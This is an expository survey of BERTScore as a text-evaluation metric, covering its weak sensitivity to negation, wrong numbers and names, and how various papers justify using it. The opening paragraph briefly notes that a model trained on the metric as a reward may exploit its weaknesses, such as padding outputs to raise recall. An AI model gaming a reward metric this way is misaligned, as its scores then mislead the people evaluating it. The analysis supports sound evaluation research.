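A model trained this way may learn to exploit the metric's weaknesses. Training on recall alone, for example, would encourage long outputs, because extra text can't lower recall by much. A high BERTScore is also weak evidence that such a model is good, just as COMET scores overstate the quality of translation systems tuned to it. A paper that uses BERTScore as a reward should therefore evaluate its model with human ratings or a very different metric.

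### How papers justify using it

Most papers don't explain their choice of metrics. Schmidtová and colleagues found that papers gave no reason for 77% of metric uses and just followed previous work for another 10%. Papers cited agreement with human judgment for only five of more than 600 uses. Yang and colleagues had people read 50 papers closely and found that none of the mentions of BERTScore specified which quality it was supposed to measure.

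When authors give a reason for using BERTScore, it is often that the metric correlates with human judgment. Manuals and textbooks also make this claim without naming the tasks it was tested on. Lightning AI repeats it in a tutorial, just before an example about news. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that BERTScore "correlates better with human judgments than BLEU and ROUGE".

Zhang and colleagues based their main claim on the output of 363 systems, of which 351 translated text and 12 wrote image captions. In translation, the source sentence largely determines what a good translation must contain, so a large departure from the reference is often a mistake. This is much less true of advice, reviews or answers to open questions.

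#### Health advice during a wildfire

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation*, used BERTScore to evaluate health advice for the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, describing the metric as "highly correlated with human judgment". Their system read air-quality data for a neighbourhood near the fire and wrote recommendations for healthy people and for people with lung disease. They ran it ten times and compared the results with advice from Google's air-quality service, which they treated as the correct answer.

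For 10 January, the reference was Google's advice that people with lung disease reduce the intensity of outdoor activities. The system's recommendation with the lowest BERTScore was to avoid all outdoor activities and stay inside with the windows closed. The system put that day's average fine-particle level at about 167, presumably in micrograms per cubic metre. At that level, the US Environmental Protection Agency tells people with lung disease to avoid all physical activity outdoors, so the lowest-scoring recommendation was closer to official US guidance than the reference was.

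Gao and colleagues also took the lack of outliers in their plot of the scores as evidence that the advice consistently matched Google's in meaning. But an outlier is a score far from the others, so ten equally poor recommendations wouldn't produce any. Their results show how closely the system's wording and content resembled Google's advice. Doctors or public-health experts would have had to read the advice to judge whether it was sound.

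#### Compliance and medical corrections

*COMPASS* (2026) presents a system that assesses AI projects for compliance, ethics and sustainability. It describes BERTScore as "substantially more aligned with human judgements" than BLEU or ROUGE, and leaves human checks to a later stage. It uses BERTScore only to test whether the system's assessments become more specific to a user's document when the system can look up relevant text. Similarity to the document is reasonable evidence of that, but it doesn't show that an assessment is right about compliance. BERTScore's correlation with human judgements of translations doesn't show that either.

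Medical error correction is a riskier use. In *MEDEC* (2024), Asma Ben Abacha and colleagues had language models find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. They scored the corrected sentences by averaging ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. A wrong sentence and its correction may differ only in the name of a drug, so most of the similarity comes from words that didn't need correcting. *MEDEC* separately measures whether a model detects that a note contains an error and identifies the sentence containing it. Those results are easier to interpret because each answer is either right or wrong.

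#### Reviews, answers and translations

In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), BERTScore is one of the measures that compare AI-written peer reviews with all the human reviews of the same paper. Human reviewers often notice different problems. An AI reviewer that found a serious flaw they had all missed would get no credit for it in this comparison.

The organisers of LongEval, a shared task on answering scientific questions, used ROUGE and BERTScore as their main measures of answer quality. According to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), they also checked what share of the documents cited in each answer were in the reference set. This check catches answers that sound right but cite the wrong papers, an error BERTScore could easily miss.

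*Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026) has a better justification for using BERTScore than most papers, because it is about translation. It uses BERTScore as the main metric for translations from Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, and cites the 2025 WMT results, including the comparison with LLM judges. But in those results, BERTScore beat the general-purpose judges only when scoring single texts, and it lost to GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 when scoring whole systems. The Coptic study compares methods by their average scores, which is closer to the whole-system comparison that BERTScore lost.

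#### Summaries written by large language models

Even in summarization, where BERTScore is now standard, the older evidence may not apply to current systems. *References Matter* tested several metrics on two collections of summaries. On news summaries from systems built between 2017 and 2019, BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance, but not of consistency with the article. In the second collection, four large language models summarized 48 documents in 12 genres. For individual summaries in that collection, all the metrics had weak or no correlation with human ratings.

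The lack of bad summaries may explain part of the drop. The four models' average ratings were all between 4.07 and 4.82 on a scale of 1 to 5, which left little variation for any metric to track. The raters also scored some of the models above the human-written references. For coherence, for example, Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 and the references 4.54. BERTScore may therefore score a summary lower for improving on its reference, as in translation.

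#### Giving the score a scale

Authors can make a BERTScore easier to interpret even without human ratings. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares machine-written descriptions of researchers' work with descriptions written by people. It also scores paraphrases of the human descriptions to show what a text with nearly the same meaning would get. The paraphrases' score can serve as the top of a scale, and the score of the random pairs that *RECOM* recommends can serve as the bottom. If random pairs scored 0.80, paraphrases 0.95 and a system's texts 0.86, the system would be 40% of the way from the bottom to the top. That is much more informative than 0.86 alone, although the scale still measures only similarity.

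### The case against generic metrics

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call BERTScore, ROUGE and general "helpfulness" ratings "often counterproductive". They object mainly that a system can earn a high score by resembling a reference, whether or not the user got what they needed. Developers with ready-made metrics are also tempted to skip what El Filali and Bedar consider the most important step, reading the system's outputs and sorting its failures into types. The problem is worse for AI agents, which take many steps and use software tools. An agent's report that it has booked a flight can match the reference perfectly even if there is no booking.

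This is an argument from experience, and El Filali and Bedar don't measure how often such metrics mislead developers. Developers also can't read 100,000 outputs after every change to a system, while BERTScore can process them in minutes. It can be useful for a kind of testing that El Filali and Bedar themselves describe, in which developers only want to know whether a new version has broken something, so the change in a score matters more than its level. If the average drops sharply on a fixed set of questions, someone should read the answers. A steady average is less informative, because a few serious errors would hardly move it.

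Yang and colleagues are more favourable, recommending BERTScore and similar metrics to supplement or replace BLEU and ROUGE because these metrics give credit for paraphrases. But they advise against using BERTScore as the main evidence of factual accuracy in summaries or answers. They also ask authors to state which quality each metric is meant to measure. For BERTScore, an accurate statement would be "We use BERTScore to measure how similar each answer is to the reference."

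## Why an added "not" barely lowers the score

Similarity to a reference is a poor guide to accuracy when the candidate differs from it by one decisive word. Take the reference "the drug is safe" and the candidate "the drug is not safe", with these invented similarities:

| Candidate token | the | drug | is | not | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match in the reference | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

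Each word that the sentences share pairs with its own copy, in both directions. Recall covers only the reference's four tokens, while precision also counts "not":

$$R=\frac{0.98+0.97+0.95+0.90}{4}=0.95,\qquad P=\frac{0.98+0.97+0.95+0.70+0.90}{5}=0.90,\qquad F=0.924$$

The correct paraphrase "taking this medicine does no harm" shares no words with the reference. If its best matches averaged 0.80 in both directions, it would score 0.80, and the false statement would score 0.12 higher. Rescaling would widen that gap without changing the order.

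An exact copy of the reference would score 1, so adding "not" lowers the score by 0.076. The shared words have a new neighbour, so their vectors change slightly. This lowers their average match from 1 to 0.95 and takes 0.05 off both precision and recall. "Not" itself takes another 0.05 off precision because nothing in the reference matches it well.

### One token among many

The loss from the extra token shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose a candidate has precision $P$, and someone adds a token whose best match is $s$, which brings the length to $n$ tokens. If the vectors of the other tokens stay as they were, the new precision is

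$$P'=\frac{(n-1)P+s}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P-P'=\frac{P-s}{n}$$

The loss is the old precision minus the new token's best match, divided by the candidate's length. With an old precision and a recall of 0.95, and a best match of 0.70 for "not", it works out as follows:

| Candidate length in tokens | Loss of precision | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
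| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Recall doesn't fall at all under this assumption. It could even rise, because the reference's tokens have one more token to choose from.

Even if "not" had zero similarity to every reference token, precision would fall by only 0.038 in a 25-token candidate. Precision is an average, so a token's influence depends on how well it matches and how many other tokens there are, not on how it changes the meaning. In "the drug is very safe", the word "very" would lower precision exactly as much as "not" if its best match were also 0.70.

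Averaging over a test set makes the loss nearly disappear. If all candidates were 25 tokens long and one in ten had an added "not", the system's average F1 would fall by 0.0005, well below WMT's 2025 threshold of 0.0029 for a significant difference on the metric itself.

Leaving out a "not" lowers the score as much as adding one. With "the drug is not safe" as the reference and "the drug is safe" as the candidate, precision and recall swap values and F1 is still 0.924. Replacing a word with its opposite can lower the score even less, because there is no extra token. If "dangerous" matched "safe" at 0.85 and the other three matches stayed the same, "the drug is dangerous" would have an F1 of 0.938 against the reference "the drug is safe".

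### Why the other vectors change so little

The derivation assumes that adding "not" leaves the other words' vectors unchanged, but contextual embeddings are designed to change with context. If "not" sharply altered the vectors of the words around it, both precision and recall would drop. How much those vectors change depends on what the language model learned in training.

BERT and RoBERTa tend to give similar vectors to words that fit the same contexts. This helps BERTScore match "costs" with "prices", but opposites fit the same contexts too, so it can also match "dangerous" with "safe".

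*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found a further problem with how BERT handles "not", using simple statements about categories. In statements such as "A robin is a ___", BERT always gave the true category, "bird", a higher probability than a false one. In negated statements such as "A robin is not a ___", the false category makes the sentence true, but BERT never gave it the higher probability. The larger version of BERT still had "robin" and "bird" as its top two guesses for the negated robin sentence.

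Negation did affect BERT's predictions on a second set of sentences, designed to sound natural. The larger BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every negated sentence, and the smaller version did so in 87.5% of them. On matching sentences designed to sound less natural, both fell back to 0%. BERT may therefore have learned how particular negated phrases usually continue rather than a general rule about "not". The second set had only 16 items, so the exact percentages mean little.

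Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 42,867 factual statements and their negations. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. In six of the eight groups of facts, its rankings of possible answers with and without the negation had a correlation of 0.85 or more, but the top answer stayed the same in at most 54% of cases in any group. The task is a little unfair to the model, which has to give an answer even when there is no good one.

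Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn from, but their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of statements like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly, but only 20% of new ones, whether they were negated or not. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. A model like BERT can therefore learn what "not" does, but it doesn't learn this reliably by predicting missing words.

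These results are indirect evidence about BERTScore. BERT predicts the missing word from the final layer's vector at the blank, so if the prediction barely changes, the information used to make it has barely changed. But BERTScore uses the vectors of visible words from a middle layer, and its default English model is RoBERTa, which neither study tested. Tests of the score itself are therefore more informative.

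### What idf weighting can change

Idf weighting replaces the equal shares with unequal ones. If the added token has weight $u$ and the other candidate tokens have a total weight of $W$, the loss of precision becomes

$$P-P'=\frac{u}{W+u}\,(P-s)$$

"Not" is a fairly common word, so its weight is usually modest. Suppose 60% of the references contain "the", 40% "is", 10% "not", 2% "drug" and 1% "safe". Their weights are then 0.51, 0.92, 2.30, 3.91 and 4.61. "Not" has 19% of the candidate's total weight, slightly less than the 20% it had when all words counted equally. F1 falls from 0.924 to 0.914, mainly because "safe", whose match is only 0.90, now counts more than any other word.

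An added "not" lowers the score more if negation is rare in the references. If none of 1,000 references contained "not", the word would have a weight of about 6.9, which is 41% of the total. F1 would drop noticeably, to 0.885, but would still be well above the correct paraphrase's 0.80.

Idf weighting gives "not" less weight in a collection with many negations, such as a set of drug warnings, where negation errors may matter most. If every reference contained "not", its weight would be zero, and adding or removing one would change the score only through its effect on the other tokens. Idf weighting also doesn't change the similarities between tokens, so "dangerous" still matches "safe" at 0.85 no matter how much weight it gets.

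### How far scores fall on negated text

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, measured how much negation lowers BERTScore on 2,000 texts from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used a program to negate the sentences, then scored the results against the originals, so an unchanged text would score 1. One sentence about a footballer, "He's quick, he's a very complete player and in great form", became a statement that he's *not* a very complete player.

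Their BERTScore averages were between 0.81 and 0.86, both with and without idf weighting. MoverScore and BLEU were in the same range. Only two metrics, both trained, gave lower scores. BLEURT averaged 0.77. NUBIA, which combines three language models, one of them trained on natural language inference, averaged 0.65, though on only 50 texts.

Inserting one word in the middle of a 15-word sentence lowers BLEU to 0.82 because the new word creates two two-word sequences, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences that don't match the reference. Any other inserted word would have the same effect, so the drop doesn't reflect the change in meaning. BERTScore fell about as far, so this test gives no sign that it handled negation better than a metric that only counts matching word sequences.

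Koch and colleagues' setup favoured BERTScore in two ways. They used rescaled scores, which make every drop look bigger. With a baseline of 0.83, like RoBERTa-large's, a rescaled drop of 0.14 to 0.19 would be a raw drop of only 0.02 to 0.03. They also used the recommended deberta-xlarge-mnli, which is trained on natural language inference, yet the negated texts still scored high. A likely reason is that the model receives both sentences together during that training and can compare them directly. BERTScore runs it on each text separately, and nothing in the training forces the token vectors of a sentence and its negation apart.

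In another experiment, Koch and colleagues repeated the end of a sentence up to as many times as the original had tokens. BERTScore fell to zero, the level of random sentence pairs, even though almost every token in the result has a copy in the reference. Precision would have stayed high if the vectors hadn't changed. The small loss worked out earlier for "costs went up up up up steeply" therefore doesn't carry over to extreme repetition. Editing a text can change the model's vectors a lot, but adding a "not" changes them much less.

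Nobody rated the negated texts, so it is unclear how far the scores should have fallen. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the program may have negated only part of a long sentence. Their negated example still describes the footballer as quick, so a fair reader might deduct only part of the score.

#### Comparing the drop with human penalties

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did ask people. They designed 34 ways to alter a text across six tasks, including translation, summarization and image captioning. Fifteen computer science graduates gave each kind of change a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change of meaning). The researchers then compared the fall in each metric's score with the fall implied by the penalties:

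$$\text{deviation}=\big(h(\text{altered})-h(\text{original})\big)-\big(f(\text{altered})-f(\text{original})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the human score and $f$ is the metric's score, both from 0 to 1. If the average human penalty for a negation were 8 out of 10 and the metric's score fell from 1 to 0.92, the deviation would be −0.80 + 0.08 = −0.72.

For translations, the penalties from BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore all differed substantially from the human penalties when the program added a negation, substituted an antonym, or changed a name or a number. BERTScore did better on harmless changes. For example, it didn't penalize alternative correct references, and it performed well when digits were changed to words.

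The graduates judged kinds of change rather than individual sentences, so every negation in a task carried the same penalty. The deviation also depends on the metric's scale. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so a version that ranked every negated sentence below every correct one could still have a large deviation. A fairer test is whether negated sentences score lower than good paraphrases.

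#### Negations that outscore paraphrases

Leung, Wein and Schneider (2022), in *Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics*, supply the figures for that comparison. They scored 20 pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, many of them from biomedical texts. They also scored sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5:

| Sentence pairs | BERTScore | Sentence-BERT | S2MATCH |
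|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its negation (20) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Rated 5, same meaning (164) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Rated 0, completely dissimilar (198) | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On average, BERTScore rated a sentence and its negation as more similar than a sentence and its paraphrase. On a scale from 0.89, the score for unrelated pairs, to 1, paraphrases are 64% of the way up and negations 91%. Human raters gave "You should do it" and "You should never do it" a similarity of 1 out of 5, while BERTScore gave them 0.97.

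The sample of negations is small and comes mostly from different sources than the paraphrases. A "not" would also lower the score less in a long biomedical sentence than in a short one. But the gap is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, and a difference in scale can't explain it, because both averages come from the same metric.

The other two metrics help separate the causes. Sentence-BERT, which turns each sentence into a single vector and is trained on inference, scored negations slightly below paraphrases, but still at 0.88. S2MATCH converts each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, instead of using a language model's vectors, and measures how much the two graphs agree. The graph marks negation explicitly, but negated pairs still scored 0.92 because the mark is one element among many. Averaging can therefore keep the score high even when the representation records the negation,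 so better vectors alone might not be enough.

#### A test that BERTScore passes

He and colleagues, whose tests exposed the problem with shortened summaries, also negated sentences in translations and summaries. They don't list negation among BERTScore's blind spots, but a metric passes their test if its score keeps falling as they negate more sentences. The drop can be small, even though they set out to check for a "commensurate" one.

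BERTScore is almost certain to pass such a test, because a drop of only 0.001 per step is enough. By the formula above, an added token lowers precision whenever it matches worse than the average token, and "not" nearly always does if the reference has no negation. This result is compatible with the others because a negation does lower BERTScore, but by far too little.

### Training a metric on negated sentences

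A language model can learn about negation from labelled examples, so researchers have tried training a metric on them. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) introduces a dataset for this purpose called CANNOT. Most of its negated pairs come from a collection of Wikipedia claims and false versions of them. The researchers kept 14,970 pairs that shared most of their words and had similar lengths. They added 271 contradictions from two existing test sets and 2,110 sentences from online reviews, which they negated with their own program.

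A language model then wrote a paraphrase of each original sentence, so that the training data would also include pairs with the same meaning. The researchers also added a copy of each pair with the sentences in reverse order, which brought the total to 68,780 pairs. Half were negated pairs, labeled 0, and half were paraphrases, labeled 1. To preserve the ability to detect other errors, the researchers mixed in 9,264 translations with human ratings from WMT.

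They used the mixture to train NegBLEURT, which starts from a very small version of BLEURT. To see what it had learned, they ran it on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors, where a higher number means that an error lowers the score more:

| Error in the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 |
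| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Noun removed | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Gender changed | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 |

On the same measure, BERTScore gets 0.21 for negation and 0.15 for antonyms, so NegBLEURT is more than four times as sensitive to negation. But shuffling all the words in a sentence hardly changes NegBLEURT's score, and a misspelling lowers it more than a missing noun does. A developer who used only NegBLEURT could therefore choose a system whose output is spelled correctly but makes no sense.

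Anschütz and colleagues conclude that NegBLEURT preserves or even improves the detection of other errors, but this overstates the results, given the figures for shuffled words. Some of NegBLEURT's weaknesses could come from its small size rather than from training on negation, because BLEURT-20 is a different and much larger model than the one they started from. A comparison with the original small model would have settled this, but the table doesn't include it.

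NegMPNet, a model that turns sentences into vectors, allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested it against the exact model they had started from. Its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and its sensitivity to antonyms from 0.07 to 0.24. On a general benchmark for such models, its average classification score rose from 65.1 to 70.8, but clustering fell from 43.7 to 38.5 and retrieval from 43.1 to 36.1. On SciFact, a retrieval task with scientific claims, its score fell by more than half, from 65.6 to 30.8. A search engine should usually treat a document that denies a claim as relevant to it, so moving their vectors apart can make search worse, even though a metric for accuracy needs that separation.

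The choice of training examples also matters. Without the Wikipedia claims, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation dropped from 0.93 to 0.35, and its sensitivity to antonyms from 0.38 to 0.10. Part of the drop is probably due to having fewer examples, since these claims made up most of the data. But many of the false versions of the claims swap a word for its opposite, while the program that negated the reviews only adds or removes negations of verbs. A metric trained only on "is" and "is not" might miss the reversal in "the trial failed to show a benefit", which doesn't use "not".

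### Negation in newer models

BERTScore can run on many different encoders, but switching to a newer one may not fix this. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several models that had surpassed BERT on general benchmarks, including the GTE, BGE and E5 families. These models turn a whole sentence into one vector. In one example, people had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical to the original sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine models placed the original closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth rated the two equally close.

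The example is worse than the typical case. Cao took thousands of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, negated the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in about 23% of cases when the partner was rated between 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 52% when the partner was rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which means roughly equivalent but different in some details. The negation was also closer than nearly all of the unrelated partners, but this is harder to call a mistake, because a negation like "the horse is not white" is still about the same thing as the original sentence.

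Cao's remedy leaves the model unchanged and reweights the numbers in its vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term for each position. For each position $k$, Cao calculated how much more it contributes to a sentence's similarity with a paraphrase than to its similarity with a negation. The average of that difference over the training examples is $\bar v^k$, and the position's weight is

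$$w^k=\frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_{j}e^{a\bar v^j}}$$

where a larger $a$ puts more emphasis on the positions that respond to negation. Cao reports significant improvements in telling negations from paraphrases. Users can switch the weights off for search and other tasks that depend on topic, which avoids the kind of loss that NegMPNet suffered. BERTScore also uses cosine similarities, so the same method could be tried on its token vectors, but Cao tested only whole sentences.

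More recent models still have trouble with negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to five search collections and checked how well the top 20 results covered the facts being searched for. On one measure of coverage, Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 0.27 on the collection with the largest drop, and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small lost 0.25. BM25, an older method that matches words, lost 0.13. Some loss is natural because the additions gave every method more to find, but on this measure both embedding models did worse than BM25 on all five collections.

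*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a problem similar to the blank-filling results in current large language models, both open and commercial. When questions were repeated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Answering a negated question is a different task from comparing two sentences, so a model that fails at the first may still detect a contradiction when it is given both texts together. BERTScore, however, runs its model on each text separately.

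## Testing it on near-copies that contain an error

Two published tests of how well BERTScore detects errors got different results because they compared different things. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, put errors into translations and found that BERTScore fell in 98.1% of cases. Chen and Eger used BERTScore to choose between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and the choice was right only 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both tests ran BERTScore on RoBERTa-large and included negations, wrong names and wrong numbers.

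A minimal-change test compares a text with a damaged version of itself. A near-copy test compares a correct paraphrase of the reference with a copy of the reference that contains an error. Here is one item of each kind for the reference "The company sold 40 trucks in March":

| Test | Should score higher | Words shared with the reference | Should score lower | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
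| Minimal-change | The firm sold 40 lorries in March. | 5 of 7 | The firm sold 70 lorries in March. | 4 of 7 |
| Near-copy | The firm found buyers for forty lorries in March. | 3 of 7 | The company sold 70 trucks in March. | 6 of 7 |

The error is the same in both rows, but simple word counting gets the first item right and the second one wrong. Suppose that an error lowers the score by $e$ and that correct rewording lowers it by $w$. An exact copy of the reference scores 1, so the near-copy scores $1-e$ and the paraphrase scores $1-w$. The conditions for passing are then

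$$\text{minimal-change: } e>0\qquad\qquad\text{near-copy: } e>w$$

One of Chen and Eger's items shows that BERTScore can lower a sentence's score for an error and still rank it above a correct paraphrase. In the reference, President George W. Bush believes in markets but has called for voluntary action. A paraphrase with "demanded" instead of "called for" and a different word order scored 0.980 out of 1. A copy that called Bush "she" scored 0.982.

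Near-copy tests should also be harder when the texts are long. In a longer text, $e$ is smaller but $w$ is about the same, because a paraphrase usually changes words throughout.

### Noticing an error and penalizing it enough

For DEMETR, Karpinska and colleagues took 100 sentences in each of ten languages and translated them into English, mostly with Google Translate. They corrected serious mistakes by hand, then made 35 kinds of changes to the translations, one at a time. They kept the changes plausible, so a wrong month, for example, was still a number from 1 to 12. The set has about 31,000 examples.

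BERTScore's accuracy was 98.1% both overall and on the errors that Karpinska and colleagues classed as critical, such as negations and wrong names. BLEU's overall accuracy was 78.7%. Many of BLEU's failures were probably ties, which earned no credit. For example, if a translation has "lorries" where the reference has "trucks", replacing "lorries" with "vehicles" leaves BLEU unchanged because neither word matches. BERTScore almost never ties, since changing any word alters the vectors.

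A high accuracy here says little about the size of the drop. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured each drop as a share of the drop from deleting the whole translation. With $r$ as the reference, $t$ as the translation and $t'$ as the damaged version, the measure is

$$z=\frac{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,t')}{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,\text{empty})}$$

(They used a full stop as the "empty" text because most metrics reject one with no characters.) These are BERTScore's averages for some of the changes:

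| Change to the translation | Severity | Average $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Critical | 0.044 |
| Wrong gender of a pronoun | Critical | 0.067 |
| Wrong verb aspect ("is being" for "has been") | Major | 0.099 |
| Spaces around punctuation marks | Minor | 0.26 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | Minor | 0.33 |

Putting a sentence in lower case lowers its BERTScore more than seven times as much as a wrong number does. RoBERTa uses different tokens for "March" and "march", and lower-casing can change several tokens at once, while a wrong number usually changes one or two. A system that got every number right but wrote in lower case could therefore score below one that capitalized correctly but got numbers wrong.

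### The same translations under both tests

Hanna and Bojar effectively ran both kinds of test, which they called the easy and hard settings, on one set of German-to-English machine translations. Each example had three English versions: the faulty machine translation, an editor's correction of it, and an independently written translation. One faulty version was "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features". The editor added "who" and "have". The independent version was "Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso usually have several common characteristics".

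If the independent version is the reference, BERTScore has to score the edited translation above the faulty one. Those two are nearly identical, so this is a minimal-change test. If the edited translation is the reference, BERTScore has to score the independent version above the faulty one, even though the faulty one is a near-copy with 13 of the reference's 15 words and the independent version has only nine.

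| Error in the machine translation | Examples | Accuracy, independent reference | Accuracy, edited reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 135 | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Untranslated word | 55 | 100% | 72.7% |
| Wrong word | 171 | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong inflection | 72 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Wrong derivation | 16 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Missing word | 164 | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong contraction | 14 | 100% | 50.0% |

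This is the clearest evidence for why the published tests disagree. Both columns use the same sentences and errors, and only the choice of reference differs. With edited references, BERTScore was no better than guessing except on untranslated words, where a German word in an English sentence stands out. Its accuracy in that setting rose with the number of errors in the translation, as expected if each error adds to $e$ while $w$ stays the same. BLEU did far worse, with accuracy below 50% in every row for independent references and below 13% for edited ones.

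Hanna and Bojar's results suggest that BERTScore is better at comparing closely related systems than very different ones when the reference is independent, although their paper suggests the opposite may be true. Related systems often produce nearly the same sentence, and BERTScore chose the better of two such sentences at least 97% of the time. Very different systems are more likely to differ in how closely they happen to follow the reference's wording, and BERTScore has trouble with those differences.

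### Sensitivity to style

In the same set, the two correct translations of each sentence had an average BERTScore of only 0.587 when compared with each other. (Hanna and Bojar used rescaled scores throughout.) Scores were much higher for essays by English learners. Eleven annotators had each corrected the same essays, so Hanna and Bojar could leave out some of one annotator's corrections and score the result against another annotator's full correction. Sentences with five remaining errors averaged 0.812.

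This is probably because all the essay versions started from the same sentence and kept most of its wording, errors included. The two translations came from different people and shared only their meaning. Shared wording therefore raised BERTScore more than correctness did. The comparison across two datasets is rough, and a grammatical error like "keep" for "keeps" deserves only a small penalty because the meaning survives. But a score of 0.587 for a correct translation is hard to justify on the same scale.

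Hanna and Bojar also concluded from the essays that BERTScore ranks sentences by how many errors they contain. Their averages give less support for this than they suggest:

| Errors left in | Score with the errors | Score with all errors corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.014 |
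| 5 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.009 |

Relative to the corrected sentence, five errors lower the score by no more than one error does. The scores in the second column fall by a total of 0.029 as errors increase, but the scores of the fully corrected versions fall by the same amount. Each row includes only sentences that originally had at least that many errors, and annotators can disagree more about how to correct sentences with many errors, which lowers the score of any version.

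#### Small words

Hanna and Bojar's third dataset sorts German sentences by what makes them hard to translate, such as an ambiguous word or an unusual verb form. BERTScore had to score a second correct translation above one or two incorrect ones. It did so in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. Because 71% of the items had two incorrect translations, guessing would succeed about 38% of the time, so BLEU did no better than chance.

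BERTScore was right every time for ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, where a mistake usually produces a plainly different word. It was right only 42.9% of the time for function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, and 40.0% of the time for punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" and the other correct translation is "You're crazy, right?", but an incorrect version, "You're crazy, are not you?", is closer to the reference's wording. These categories are small, some with as few as five items, and three correct answers out of seven would give 42.9%, so the results suggest where BERTScore has trouble but can't establish how often.

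### Which errors get through

Chen and Eger's suite is much larger, with up to 2,000 items per error type in a single dataset. It includes translations, news summaries and sentences from PAWS, the collection of word-swapped pairs that Zhang and colleagues used. The correct candidate is either a paraphrase that people had approved or the reference translated into another language and back. A program made the incorrect candidate by putting an error into the reference. If the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak", BERTScore has to score "Emerging markets will remain weak" higher than "Emerging economies won't remain weak".

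Accuracy on the sentence-level items, which Chen and Eger group under translation, is far below accuracy on DEMETR for every metric that both studies tested:

| Metric | DEMETR, all errors | Near-copies, all errors | Near-copies, meaning errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| BLEURT | 98.1% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
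| BARTScore | 88.2% | 78.4% | 77.8% |

BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds one text when given the other. It had the lowest accuracy on DEMETR among the metrics discussed here that use a language model, but the highest overall accuracy on near-copies. The two studies may have used different versions. Chen and Eger's version had further training on paraphrases, which should reduce the penalty for rewording. Even so, a good result on a minimal-change test does not guarantee a good result on near-copies.

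BERTScore is good at detecting some errors of form, so its accuracy is lower when only meaning errors are counted. In translations, it caught every sentence with shuffled words and 85% of spelling mistakes, but only 55% of verbs that disagreed with their subjects.

In their introduction, Chen and Eger place BERTScore among the metrics that perform at or below chance, but its averages of 65.3% and 60.9% are above 50%. The wording seems to date from an earlier set of results, in which BERTScore had idf weights and got 51.1% on meaning errors. It is still accurate for some types of error. The results for summaries give a separate figure for each type:

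| Error | How the program makes it | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation at the verb | 15.0% | 39.0% |
| Name | Swaps in a random name of the same gender | 18.0% | 67.5% |
| Number | Swaps in a random number in the same format | 39.1% | 95.0% |
| Pronoun | Swaps in another pronoun, such as "she" for "he" | 59.5% | 74.0% |
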